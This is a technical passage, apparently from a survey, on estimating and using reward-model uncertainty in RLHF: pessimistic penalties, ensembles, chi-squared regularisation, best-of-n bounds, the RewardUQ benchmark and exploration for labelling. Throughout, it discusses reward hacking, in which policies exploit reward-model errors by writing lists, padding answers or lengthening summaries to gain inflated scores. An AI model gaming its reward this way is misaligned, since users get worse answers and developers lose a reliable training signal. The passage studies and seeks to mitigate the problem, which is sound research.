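where E averages over the posterior. Only the mean of each reward appears. Developers who want the highest expected reward should therefore optimise the posterior mean and ignore the variance. A KL penalty does not change this, because it does not depend on the reward. By this standard, an answer with an even chance of being worth 0 or 2.2 is slightly better than one that is certainly worth 1.

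Justifying pessimism requires a further premise. Developers may want a guarantee that holds for every plausible reward function, not only on average. They may be risk-averse, because a policy much worse than its predecessor would harm them more than an equally large improvement would help. Or they may distrust the posterior.

In practice, the most common reason to penalise uncertainty is distrust of the reward model's scores, since ordinary reward models do not output posterior means. The correction for this is shrinkage, which differs somewhat from a variance penalty. For a score m with error variance v and a prior with mean 0 and variance s², the posterior mean is m − m · v/(s² + v). Among high scores, shrinkage lowers the uncertain ones most, as a penalty would, but it raises scores below the prior mean, which a penalty would lower further.

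Banerjee and colleagues formalise the argument from risk aversion in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. They compare two policies that maximise estimated reward within a limited distance of the reference policy. The distance is based on squared changes in probability, and for the variance-aware policy each squared change is multiplied by the variance of the error in the estimated reward. If the errors are independent and normally distributed around the truth, the variance-aware policy is no more likely than the ordinary one to do worse than the reference policy on true reward.

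For example, suppose two prompts each have two possible answers, and the better answer leads by a true margin of 1. The estimated margin has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the first prompt and 4 on the second. The ordinary policy changes its probabilities in proportion to the estimated margins, and it ends up worse than the reference 31% of the time. The variance-aware policy first divides each estimated margin by its variance, which reduces that risk to 2%. But the variance-aware policy changes its probabilities less overall, so if both estimates are exact, the ordinary policy gains about 40% more. Banerjee and colleagues describe their theorem as a trade-off between risk and reward.

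### A penalty from an imaginary adversary

Hahami and colleagues start from the worst case instead. They replace an answer's single score with a distribution p over its reward, such as the scores of an ensemble. An imaginary adversary may swap p for a less favourable distribution Q, but pays for the change. The effective reward is the lowest value the adversary can reach:

minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p).

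The algebra that gave the optimal policy π* also solves this problem. Let Q* be p multiplied by exp(−r/β) and rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one. Then

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

The first term on the right is zero when Q equals Q*, so the effective reward is

−β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)] = mean − variance/(2β) + (third central moment)/(6β²) − …

When β is very large, the penalty for changing p prevents the adversary from changing it, and the effective reward is the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and the effective reward falls to the lowest score in the ensemble. If p is Gaussian, every term after the variance is zero, so the effective reward is exactly mean − variance/(2β).

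Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 2 and the other two score it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the sample variance is 2.84.

| β | Adversary's weight on the two low scores | Exact effective reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 93% | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.25 | nearly 100% | −1.60 | −4.49 |

At β = 1 the Gaussian formula gives too high a score because it leaves out the third moment, which is negative when a few models score far below the rest. When β is less than 0.44, it gives a score below −2, lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the formula as the default because small ensembles estimate higher moments badly. With five members, even the variance has a typical relative error of 71%. But when β is small and the ensemble is split, the formula can give a score that is far too low.

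Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the coefficient of the policy's KL penalty for simplicity, and note that the derivation does not require this. When the two are equal, the policy in the Gaussian case is proportional to π_ref · exp(mean/β − variance/(2β²)). Halving β then doubles the influence of the mean but quadruples that of the variance. At β = 0.1, an answer whose reward has a standard deviation of 1 needs a mean 5 points higher than an answer whose reward is known exactly to get the same weight relative to π_ref.

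The adversary also cannot use a reward that p rules out. If all ten models give an answer a score of 2, its effective reward is 2 at every β, even if the answer is terrible. This makes the formula less useful to developers who distrust the posterior, because the size of the penalty depends on that same posterior.

Economists call the same expression the entropic risk measure, which describes a person with an exponential aversion to losses. The formula applies this aversion to each answer separately, but a deployed policy answers many prompts. Independent errors largely average out across prompts, but shared errors do not. A risk-averse developer should therefore worry most about shared errors, which cause no disagreement.

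### A bonus from almost the same formula

Hahami and colleagues also derive a formula in which uncertainty raises the reward. It comes from control as inference, an approach that treats choosing an answer as a problem of inference. An answer is either "optimal" or not, and it is optimal with probability exp(r/β), once the rewards have been shifted so that the highest possible one is 0. Averaging that probability over p, then applying Bayes' rule with the reference policy as the prior, gives the effective reward

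β · log E_p[exp(r/β)],

or mean + variance/(2β) in the Gaussian case. The ten-model answer is then worth 1.78 at β = 1, instead of −0.46.

Hahami and colleagues call this the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward under the assumed likelihood, when robustness is not a concern. The bonus comes from that likelihood, which is exponential in the reward. Because the exponential curves upwards, a chance of a very high reward raises the average more than an equal chance of a very low one lowers it. If the probability of being "optimal" rose linearly with the reward, its average would depend only on the mean reward. A Bayesian who maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty arrives at π_ref · exp(mean/β), which has no bonus or penalty for uncertainty.

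### What pessimism guarantees

Zhu and colleagues prove the basic theorem for rewards that are linear in fixed features. Their error bound defines a set of coefficients that contains the true θ* with probability at least 1 − δ. For each policy, they compute the lowest average reward that any θ in the set allows, measured relative to a reference vector v. This pessimistic value is

Ĵ(π) = θ̂ · (z̄ − v) − w(π), with w(π) = f · √((z̄ − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(z̄ − v)).

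Here z̄ is the average feature vector of the policy's answers and f is the size of the error bound. The pessimistic policy π̂ maximises Ĵ.

Let J be the true value on the same scale and π* the policy that is best under the true reward. If θ* is in the set, then

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − Ĵ(π*) ≤ 2w(π*).

The first step holds because Ĵ never exceeds J, the second because π̂ has the highest Ĵ, and the third because the estimate θ̂ · (z̄ − v) differs from the true value by at most w. The bound on the loss therefore depends only on how well the comparisons cover the best policy's answers. If developers maximise the estimate without subtracting w, the same reasoning gives only a bound of w(π*) + w(π̂), where π̂ is now the resulting policy, which may favour the answers with the largest w.

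Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers in which maximum likelihood has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n above 1, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the developers compare A with B many times but C with B only once. C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison, and if it does, maximum likelihood gives C the highest score allowed. Choosing C instead of A loses 2 units of reward, so the expected loss is about 0.54, and more comparisons between A and B do not reduce it. A pessimistic policy would choose A because a single win leaves C's interval very wide.

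They also prove that no method can do better, up to a constant, on the hardest problem with a given level of coverage. That constant includes the factor 1/γ, which grows exponentially with the range of rewards. A guarantee for the hardest problem also doesn't ensure good average performance. If the prior is correct, the policy that maximises the posterior mean reward has the highest expected true reward of all policies, including pessimistic ones.

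The theoretical penalty would be severe if developers used it directly. With 2,048 features the multiplier is on the order of 45, so even a margin with a standard deviation of 0.063 would lose about 2.8 points. In practice, developers treat the multiplier as a setting to tune, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Because w depends on the average features, errors can cancel between answers. Suppose a policy writes answers that are 4 units longer than the reference answers on half of the prompts and 4 units shorter on the other half. Any error in the length coefficient cancels in the policy's average reward. With the earlier figures for accuracy and length, a penalty on each answer's margin would still count an uncertainty of 2.14 for every answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that penalties on individual answers are generally more pessimistic than a worst case taken over the whole policy, which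 their method, AdvPO, uses.

### Penalising the lack of coverage itself

A penalty can also provide a guarantee without any estimate of the uncertainty of individual answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume only that the reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference policy's answers to a prompt. They measure coverage by C_π, the average of π/π_ref over the answers of a policy π. The coverage bound from the discussion of distribution shift says that the average error under π is at most √C_π · ε. Since the product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares,

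true reward of π ≥ estimated reward − √C_π · ε ≥ estimated reward − (β/2) · C_π − ε²/(2β)

for any positive β. The last term does not depend on the policy. Maximising this lower limit therefore means penalising C_π, which is the same as penalising the χ² divergence, defined here as (C_π − 1)/2. The argument used for the theorem of Zhu and colleagues then bounds the loss relative to any target policy π* by

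√C · ε + (β/2) · C + ε²/(2β), where C is the target's coverage coefficient.

With β = ε/√C, this equals 2√C · ε. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a loss below √C · ε/4, so the χ² penalty is within a constant factor of optimal.

The optimal policy under this penalty is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · max{0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β},

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The multiplier on each answer's probability rises linearly with the reward, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. At β = 0.1, a rare answer that scores 1 point above all the others becomes about 11 times more likely under the χ² penalty and about 22,000 times more likely under the KL penalty.

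The difference is large in the earlier example, where rare trick answers score 5 but have a true quality of −2. With a KL penalty and β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives trick answers 75% of the time, and its average quality is −1.0. The best β raises the average quality only to 0.75, while the best χ² penalty raises it to about 1.8. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, likewise conclude that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimisation.

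For best-of-n selection, Huang and colleagues bound the loss, up to a constant, by

R · C · log(R/ε)/n + √n · ε,

where R is the highest possible reward and n has to be at least of order C · log(R/ε). The first term falls as n grows because a good answer is more likely to be among the candidates. The second rises because the system searches further into the errors. Take R = 1, C = 16 and ε = 0.01, and ignore the constants. The best n is about 600, for a loss of 0.37. At n = 10,000 the second term alone reaches 1, the full range of the reward. A χ² penalty would give a bound of about 0.08.

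Best-of-n does nearly as well as any method under a stricter assumption. Let C_∞ be the largest value of π*/π_ref for any answer, rather than its average. If n is about C_∞ · log(R/ε), the loss is of order ε · √(C_∞ · log(R/ε)). But C_∞ can be exponentially larger than C. These are worst-case results, and in the trick example best-of-100 reached an average quality of 2.08, higher than with the best χ² penalty.

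Huang and colleagues turn the χ² policy into a selection method by drawing candidates from the reference policy and accepting each with a probability based on the formula above. For a fixed β, drawing more candidates cannot push the result below the guaranteed level. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while their method's accuracy did not fall. However, the best β depends on C and ε, which developers do not know. The penalty treats all departures from the reference policy alike, so an unusual answer that the reward model scores correctly is penalised as much as one it overrates.

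### Pessimism in direct methods

DPO can use the same penalty. If the objective includes a χ² penalty as well as a KL penalty, both with coefficient β, the optimal policy satisfies

r(x, y) = β · [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) + log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The χPO method of Huang, Zhan and Xie substitutes this for DPO's implicit reward, which changes one line of the loss. They prove that the number of comparisons the method needs depends on "single-policy concentrability", meaning the data must cover the policy the developers hope to match, but not every policy that training might reach.

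*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) reaches a different change to the loss by choosing the reward adversarially. The policy maximises, and the reward function r minimises,

η · [average r of the policy − average r of a baseline policy − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L(r),

where L is the usual loss on the comparisons and η sets the strength of the adversary. The adversary wants to give the policy's answers low rewards, but it pays through L if those rewards contradict the data.

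If the order of the maximum and the minimum can be exchanged, the policy responds to each r with the familiar optimum, π_r ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β), whose reward minus the KL penalty is β · log Z(x). The baseline's average reward is the average of β · log(π_r/π_ref) + β · log Z(x) over its answers. Subtracting it removes Z(x), and what remains is

−ηβ · [average of log(π_r/π_ref) over the baseline's answers] + L(r).

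Apart from a constant, the first term is the loss used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a language model to imitate given answers. Adding an SFT loss to DPO is therefore a form of pessimism.

In the earlier example of missing coverage, two policies had the same DPO loss, although one gave the first answer 95% of the time and the other only 2%. If the baseline always gives the first answer, the SFT loss is 0.05 for the first policy and 3.9 for the second. Since the objective contains only the difference between the policy's reward and the baseline's, the reasoning behind Zhu and colleagues' theorem suggests that the comparisons need to cover only the contrast between the target policy and the baseline. The drawback is that the loss pulls the policy towards the baseline even where a new answer would be better.

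### Whether penalties help in practice

The practical argument for penalising the uncertainty of each answer rests on the premises that uncertain scores tend to be wrong, that their errors make the policy worse, and that the penalty does not suppress too many good new answers.

The premise that uncertain scores tend to be wrong has mixed support. Gleave and Irving found only a weak relation between uncertainty and error on existing summaries. Zhang and colleagues tested the premise on answers that a policy produced during reinforcement learning, recorded every ten steps. They used a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and a 7-billion-parameter one as the proxy. Their uncertainty estimate, based on the last layer's features, increased with the gap between the proxy and gold rewards on both datasets. The spread of three 3-billion-parameter reward models did not increase steadily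 with the gap on the TL;DR summaries, and using five models did not help.

This is encouraging for the last-layer estimate, but the uncertainty and the gap both tend to grow during training. Some of the relation between them may come from this shared growth, which does not show that the most uncertain answers at any given step are the most overrated. A penalty needs that to be true to choose well between answers to the same prompt.

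Eisenstein and colleagues found cases in which the premise failed badly. When they trained policies against ensembles with different pretraining seeds, the share of assistant answers in list format rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the source. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. The members of each ensemble rewarded the same habits, so their disagreement was a poor indicator of the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty fairly well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

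*Errors on uncertain answers make the policy worse.* An error does harm mainly when the reward model overestimates an answer that the policy would otherwise avoid. Selection makes overestimates likely among high scores. In the earlier example with 16 candidates, half of them unfamiliar, the winner was usually an unfamiliar answer with an inflated score, and shrinking the uncertain scores led to better choices. The premise is much weaker for answers with ordinary or low scores, whose errors are as likely to be underestimates as overestimates.

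Suppose a new answer's margin over a familiar one has a posterior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The new answer then has an 84% probability of being better. At β = 0.25, the Gaussian penalty subtracts 2 from the mean, so the policy favours the familiar answer. Whether this is reasonable depends on how much harm a bad answer would do.

Zhang and colleagues compared trained policies directly, using a combination of GPT-4 and human judgements. Penalising each answer with their uncertainty estimate produced better policies than plain PPO, winning 50% of comparisons on TL;DR and losing 30%. AdvPO beat that version by 67% to 30%, which fits the claim that penalties on individual answers are too strict. But AdvPO also had good reference answers. It beat plain PPO by 75% to 18%, and its lead fell from 57 points to 16 when PPO received the same references, so most of AdvPO's improvement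 over PPO on TL;DR probably came from the references.

Their results are less favourable to ensembles. On both datasets, AdvPO beat a policy trained with an ensemble penalty by at least as much as it beat plain PPO. This suggests the ensemble penalty gave no advantage over PPO, although the ensemble's members were also smaller than PPO's reward model.

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on how to combine an ensemble's scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues tested the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. According to Hahami and colleagues, they found that the two pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking. Later in 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data instead of synthetic labels and found only small differences between the rules in best-of-n selection. The mean was usually the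 best or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall. The pessimistic rules were slightly ahead only for the smaller reward models on TL;DR.

The minimum is vulnerable to the free offset C(x). If one member scores every answer to a prompt 5 points lower than the others do, the minimum is always that member's score. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore trained their reward models with the centring penalty described earlier.

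In reinforcement learning, they found that the score from a larger reward model sometimes fell while the training objective rose. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds. A separately trained language model, used as a judge, detected more of this decline than the larger reward model did, probably because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble.

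An ensemble's average score is more accurate than a single model's, and the spread of its scores can be used to penalise uncertainty. Experiments that compare a penalised ensemble with a single reward model don't separate these two benefits. The results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit comes from averaging, which is what a risk-neutral developer would do.

Newer evidence has not settled the question. In 2025, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 ordinary and 80 variance-aware policies for each of several combinations of language model and reward source. The true rewards of the variance-aware policies varied less, as the theory predicts. But in all but one combination, they defined an answer's true reward as the midpoint of a range of scores given by a language model. This definition guaranteed that the noise was centred on the true reward, which is the assumption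 most in doubt for real reward models.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, but in small grid worlds and with simulated annotators. Its assumption that uncertainty limits the size of the error may hold there but fail for language models. By contrast, a disagreement penalty did not reliably beat the plain average in Afrin and Shihab's small GSM8K test.

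There is a fairly strong case for averaging several reward models, but only a weak one for also penalising their disagreement. Penalising departures from the reference policy has better theoretical support because it does not rely on disagreement, but it loses more good answers.

### When new labels are available

All of this assumes that the data are fixed. A developer who can buy more labels has a reason to value variance, even if risk-neutral, because the new labels can change which answer the policy gives.

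Suppose a familiar answer has a known reward of 0, and a new answer's reward is normally distributed with mean −0.5. Without further information, the familiar answer is the better choice. If the developers could learn the new answer's reward first, they would use it only when its reward was positive, and their expected reward would be the average of max(0, r). This is 0.04 if the standard deviation is 0.5, and 0.57 if it is 2. The mean is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the variance. Higher variance helps because a better answer improves every later response, and if the new answer turns out worse, the developers can return to the familiar one having used up only the label.

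One label can provide most of this value. Suppose the new answer is equally likely to be worth 2 or −3, so its mean is again −0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it beats the familiar answer in a single comparison with probability 88% if it is worth 2 and 5% if it is worth −3. The developers should switch to the new answer if it wins, because its expected reward rises to 1.74, and keep the familiar answer if it loses. The expected reward under this plan is 0.81, compared with 1 for perfect information and 0 for no label.

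A pessimistic policy would never give the new answer. If developers collect new comparisons only from that policy's answers, they will never learn whether the new answer was good, and the uncertainty that justified the penalty will remain. An optimistic policy's mistakes are easier to correct, because when it gives an overrated answer, the resulting labels lower that answer's score. Developers can avoid the conflict by applying a penalty to the policy that users see and a bonus to the answers they send to labellers.

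For the linear reward model, Zhu and colleagues point out that a pure exploration strategy would label the pair with the largest √(Δᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ), where Δ is the difference between the two answers' features. Their pessimistic policy penalises the same quantity, but computed from the policy's average features instead of a pair of answers. In the accuracy-and-length example, the exploration strategy would select pairs that differ greatly in length.

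Pure exploration tries to learn the reward everywhere, which can waste labels. If an answer's reward has a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 1, it has almost no chance of beating a familiar answer worth 0, so learning its exact reward is practically useless. Thompson sampling, an older method from sequential decision-making, avoids much of this waste. It draws one reward function at random from the posterior and picks the answer that function scores highest. Two independent draws give a pair of answers to label. With the ten-model ensemble above and an alternative answer that every model scores 0, the two draws give different answers 32% of the time. When they differ, the pair goes to a labeller, so an answer that no model ranks first is never labelled.

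Exploration needs a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty as much as pessimism does. With a bonus based on the total uncertainty of a label, training would keep requesting labels for coin-flip pairs, whose noise never disappears. The list-format answers that the whole ensemble overrated would get little bonus if it were based on disagreement between models. Also labelling a random sample of the policy's answers would catch some of these shared errors, unless the labellers make the same mistake.

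## What the measurements show and what a theory has to explain

*RewardUQ* tests four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty under the same conditions. It deliberately leaves out policy optimisation, so that the complications of PPO and DPO don't affect its assessment of the estimates' quality.

### Four methods under common conditions

Two of the methods, an ensemble of 20 small network heads and the Bayesian linear head, keep the backbone frozen. The other two also train the backbone. One is an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, and the other applies 20 random dropout masks to a DPO-trained policy and uses its implicit reward.

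The backbones were general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and the Skywork-Reward-V2 models. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained further on about 26 million preference pairs. The LoRA and dropout methods need more compute, so the team tested them only up to 4 billion parameters. The team used UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 62,000 training comparisons, to choose settings such as the learning rate, and repeated the training on two other datasets with 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. All final tests used RewardBench.

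The linear head did best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The choice of backbone made a large difference, especially to the two methods that freeze it. These did worse than the methods that train the whole network when they used general Qwen3 backbones, but they improved greatly with Skywork backbones. Larger models scored better, but with diminishing returns, which the team attributes to overconfidence.

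Calibration looked good as measured by the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted preference probability and the observed frequency after sorting predictions into bins. This error stayed below 0.1 for the two Qwen3 models that the team examined closely, and the corresponding error for the bounds stayed below 0.01. Across all settings, the two errors typically stayed below 0.10 and 0.04, but the bound error rose sharply for the ensemble of heads at 32 billion parameters.

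### What good calibration leaves open

The calibration error means little without the accuracy. Each test pair enters the calculation twice, once in each order, so a reward model that predicts 50% for everything has a calibration error of zero. The smaller Qwen3 models' predictions did cluster around 50%.

The bound error has a similar weakness. It adds up the amounts by which the observed frequency in a bin exceeds the average upper bound, and by symmetry the lower bounds give the same total. Intervals from 0 to 1 therefore have a bound error of zero, and so do zero-width intervals around calibrated predictions. With zero-width intervals, the bound error is half the calibration error, because overestimates and underestimates balance when every pair appears in both orders. A model with a calibration error of 0.08 and no uncertainty estimate would have a bound error of 0.04, the same as the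 typical limit in *RewardUQ*.

Averages over bins can also hide intervals that do not contain the true preference probability. One answer in each RewardBench pair is meant to be clearly better. If everyone would choose it, the true probability is always 0 or 1. A reward model that gives its favoured answer an interval from 60% to 80% and is right 70% of the time then has a bound error of zero, even though none of its intervals contains the true probability. Checking individual intervals would require the true probability for each pair, or at least the repeated labels described earlier.

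The benchmark ranks methods by a different score. With T correct and F wrong predictions, of which CT and CF are confident (their two score intervals do not overlap), the ranking score is

CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT).

At α = 0, the score compares the share of correct predictions that are confident with the same share among wrong ones, whatever the accuracy. At α = 1, it is the number of confident correct predictions minus the number of confident wrong ones, divided by the number of pairs. *RewardUQ* uses α = 0.2. The choice can reverse a ranking, as two invented models show:

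| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 75% |
| Share of correct predictions that are confident | 60% | 60% |
| Share of wrong predictions that are confident | 30% | 20% |
| Ranking score at α = 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Ranking score at α = 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Ranking score at α = 1 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Model A would score even higher with no uncertainty estimate. If all its intervals had zero width, every prediction would be confident and its score at α = 0.2 would be 0.62. With 1,000 test pairs, making a wrong prediction unconfident adds 1/280 to A's score, and making a correct one unconfident subtracts 1/920. Intervals therefore raise the score only if they make fewer than 3.3 correct predictions unconfident for each wrong one, and A's intervals make about 5 unconfident.

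The width of the intervals matters as much as α. The team chose the multipliers for the uncertainties by hand, using 2 for the ensemble of heads and for dropout, and 0.5 for the linear head. Other multipliers would change how many predictions count as confident, and perhaps which method performs best.

The score may also explain some of the diminishing returns with model size. *RewardUQ* reports that confident errors became rarer in larger models, but more slowly than confident correct predictions became more common. If accuracy rose from 80% to 90% while confident errors fell from 5% to 4% of all pairs, the penalty term at α = 0.2 would rise slightly, from 0.139 to 0.143, because a larger share of the remaining errors would be confident. That share could grow because the model is overconfident, or because most of the remaining errors are on pairs with debatable labels.

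### Predicting several labels at once

All these scores are limited because they are computed one label at a time. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021), a paper on joint predictions, uses a coin to show what this misses. One forecaster believes that each toss independently lands heads with probability 2/3. Another believes that there is a 2/3 probability that the coin always lands heads and a 1/3 probability that it always lands tails. Both give tails a probability of 1/3 on the next toss, so no test on single tosses can distinguish them. But the first forecaster gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second still gives it 1/3.

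The same test works for reward models. Suppose two ensembles predict 50% for each of ten pairs, and each pair compares a long answer with a short one on a different prompt. In the first ensemble, every member has a margin of 0. In the second, half the members favour the long answer by 3 and half the short one by 3. When testers score the labels separately, both ensembles have a log loss of 1 bit per label.

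Scoring all ten labels together distinguishes the two ensembles. The joint log loss is −log₂ of the probability that an ensemble gives to the whole set of labels. For the second ensemble, this is the average of the probabilities that its members give to the whole set.

| Labels on the ten pairs | All margins 0 | Half +3, half −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine favour the long answer | 10 bits | 6.0 bits |
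| Five favour the long answer | 10 bits | 22.3 bits |

The second ensemble performs better than the first if people share a view about length, because it represents uncertainty about which view they hold. But it performs much worse if people are evenly split on each pair, because it treats label noise as epistemic uncertainty.

The simplest version of this test uses two labels for the same pair. Using different pairs requires only one label per pair, so ordinary datasets are enough. It also shows whether errors on different answers are correlated, and a policy that learns to write longer answers everywhere exploits such errors. But testers have to group pairs that are likely to share an important unknown, and ten random pairs may not. If they don't, the joint prediction is nearly the product of the individual predictions, and the test adds little.

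Wen and colleagues bound how much an agent can lose by acting on an imperfect joint prediction of τ future labels. If an action's payoff lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on those labels, an agent that picks the best action under its own joint prediction loses, on average, at most √(2d) compared with one that uses the exact posterior. Here d is the expected KL divergence between the exact joint prediction and the agent's, so a divergence of 0.02 nats limits the average loss to 0.2. Nobody can compute d for a real reward model, because the exact posterior is unknown. The joint log loss differs from d only by a constant that is the same for every method, so it can rank methods but can't show how close the best one comes to the exact posterior.

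*The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark of small synthetic problems, showed clear differences between methods once the test covered ten labels jointly. *RewardUQ* has no joint score. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) shares three authors with *From Predictions to Decisions* and takes up the other half of that paper's argument by using uncertainty to make decisions about reward learning.

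A joint test cannot detect a bias that all the annotators share, because the test labels contain it too. A good result on existing pairs also does not carry over to the new kinds of answer that an optimised policy produces.

### Tests inside the optimisation loop

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested an uncertainty estimate by its effect on answer quality. Their reward model takes a random index as an extra input, and each value of the index gives a different plausible reward function. At each step, the system drew 100 candidate answers from a small language model, Gemini Nano, and picked two to compare. A simulated annotator, built on the larger Gemini Pro, chose the better one. The team then used the learned reward for best-of-n selection and measured how often the selected answer beat an ordinary one.

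Choosing pairs by Thompson sampling, with two random draws of the index, reached a high win rate with far fewer comparisons than the best method without uncertainty estimates. It also did better than choosing the pair with the most uncertain preference. By contrast, Gleave and Irving's ensembles were no better than random at choosing pairs. However, the annotator in this experiment followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so there was no misspecified label noise or human bias. The experiment also measured only how much uncertainty estimates help in collecting labels, not whether they help restrain a policy once the labels are fixed.

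Work published since *RewardUQ* has not filled that gap for language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* proposes a method called UARM for use with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. UARM converts the width of each answer's interval into a noise variance and multiplies the result by

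signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance),

where the signal variance is the group's variance minus the average noise. The paper's abstract claims less reward hacking, although its reported experiments did not include RLHF.

UARM's formula would not fully fix the paper's own example, in which four answers have a mean reward of 9. A padded, repetitive answer scores 20 by mistake, and a good one scores 8. GRPO gives them advantages of +1.66 and −0.15, so training discourages the good answer. If the padded answer's noise has a standard deviation of 10 and the others have none, UARM lowers the padded answer's advantage to about 0.40. But the formula still subtracts the unweighted mean, which the padded answer has inflated. The good answer's advantage therefore stays negative, and the smaller divisor moves it from −0.15 to −0.23. Weighting the mean as well would help.

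Other studies do run the loop but leave the question open. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* uses grid worlds and simulated robots, not language models. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies reasoning models trained first with conservative DPO and then online. It argues that more conservative training, though meant to make the online stage safer, can worsen reward hacking when the policy reaches unfamiliar answers. Its ensemble of three 1.7-billion-parameter models supplies both the reward and the uncertainty signal, so an error shared by all three would not show up as uncertainty.

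*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* includes a small pilot that used disagreement between models to guide the choice of training pairs for DPO. The pilot had only three training seeds, too few to tell whether this helped.

The same paper describes a result by Landesberg. On 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a judge's overall correlation with the labels greatly overstated its value for picking the best of four answers, because differences between prompts produced most of the correlation. Uncertainty estimates could mislead in the same way. If a reward model is more uncertain about every answer to a legal question than about any answer to a casual one, and makes larger errors on the legal question, its uncertainty will correlate with its error, but that correlation will not help to choose between answers to the same legal question. A useful test would collect the policy's own answers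 at several points in training, get outside ratings of them, and check within each prompt whether the answers the reward model is most uncertain about are the ones it most overrates.

### Six observations to explain

The table compares the main findings with the accounts from earlier sections. "Silent" means that an account would fit the finding and its opposite equally well.

| Observation | Account that predicts it | Silent accounts | What would count against the prediction |
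|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen-backbone methods gain most from a backbone tuned for reward modelling | Learned features | Label noise, selection, finite data with fixed features | An equal gain from tuning on comparisons with shuffled labels |
| Ranking scores level off as models grow | None clearly; averaging inside wide networks comes nearest | Label noise, selection | A spread of margins that keeps pace with the error as models grow |
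| No method is best throughout | Training randomness: each method varies different parts of the network | Label noise, selection | One method that leads everywhere once all interval widths are tuned alike |
| Spread correlates weakly with error | Shared error, or a good posterior whose variances are all similar | Selection | For shared error, a correlation that stays weak after outside labels remove it; for the posterior, one that stays weak when variances differ widely |
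| Reward models disagree more as optimisation proceeds | Finite data and training randomness, combined with distribution shift | Label noise, shared error | Equal growth on answers that the comparisons cover well |
| Whole ensembles reward the same bad habit | Shared error | Label noise, training randomness | Outside ratings that show errors on unanimous answers no larger than the spread implies |

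The finding about initialisation is the best explained, because a head on a frozen backbone can use only what the backbone represents, while LoRA can adjust the representation. But the result also exposes a gap in the fixed-feature theory, whose formula treats the backbone's features as known. The Skywork backbones had been trained on about 420 times as many comparisons as UltraFeedback contains, but the matrix H includes only those used to fit the head. The other 26 million still affect the reward through the features. If those comparisons introduced a bias, every head on that backbone would start from the same biased features.

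The levelling-off with size is the hardest to explain. If wide networks average over many internal parts, as Kirsch hypothesises, large models would show too little disagreement. In *RewardUQ*, however, the ensemble heads have the same size at every scale and share one backbone, so averaging inside the backbone cannot directly make them agree. There was no sign of such an effect in the T5 experiments either, and the fixed-feature error bound grows with the number of features, which suggests more uncertainty in larger models. Since the ranking score could produce part of the levelling-off, the first step should be to measure the spread and error of margins directly at each size.

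No single method performed best, which is consistent with each method capturing a different source of variation. The result could also come from the team's decisions to tune the settings on one dataset and set the interval widths by hand.

Gleave and Irving found only a weak correlation between an ensemble's spread and its error. UARM's results come from datasets with direct ratings and include an ordinary deep ensemble as a baseline. On UltraFeedback, the ensemble's mean squared error was 0.47 on the half of the answers where it was least uncertain, while a single model without uncertainty estimates had an error of 1.48 on a random half. Much of this difference came from selecting answers whose ratings were easy to predict because they varied less, with a variance of about 1.3 instead of 3.4 (calculated from the paper's figures). The share of that variance that the model explained rose only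 from 56% to 63%. UARM itself reached 79%, so better estimates than the ensemble's spread seem possible on familiar data.

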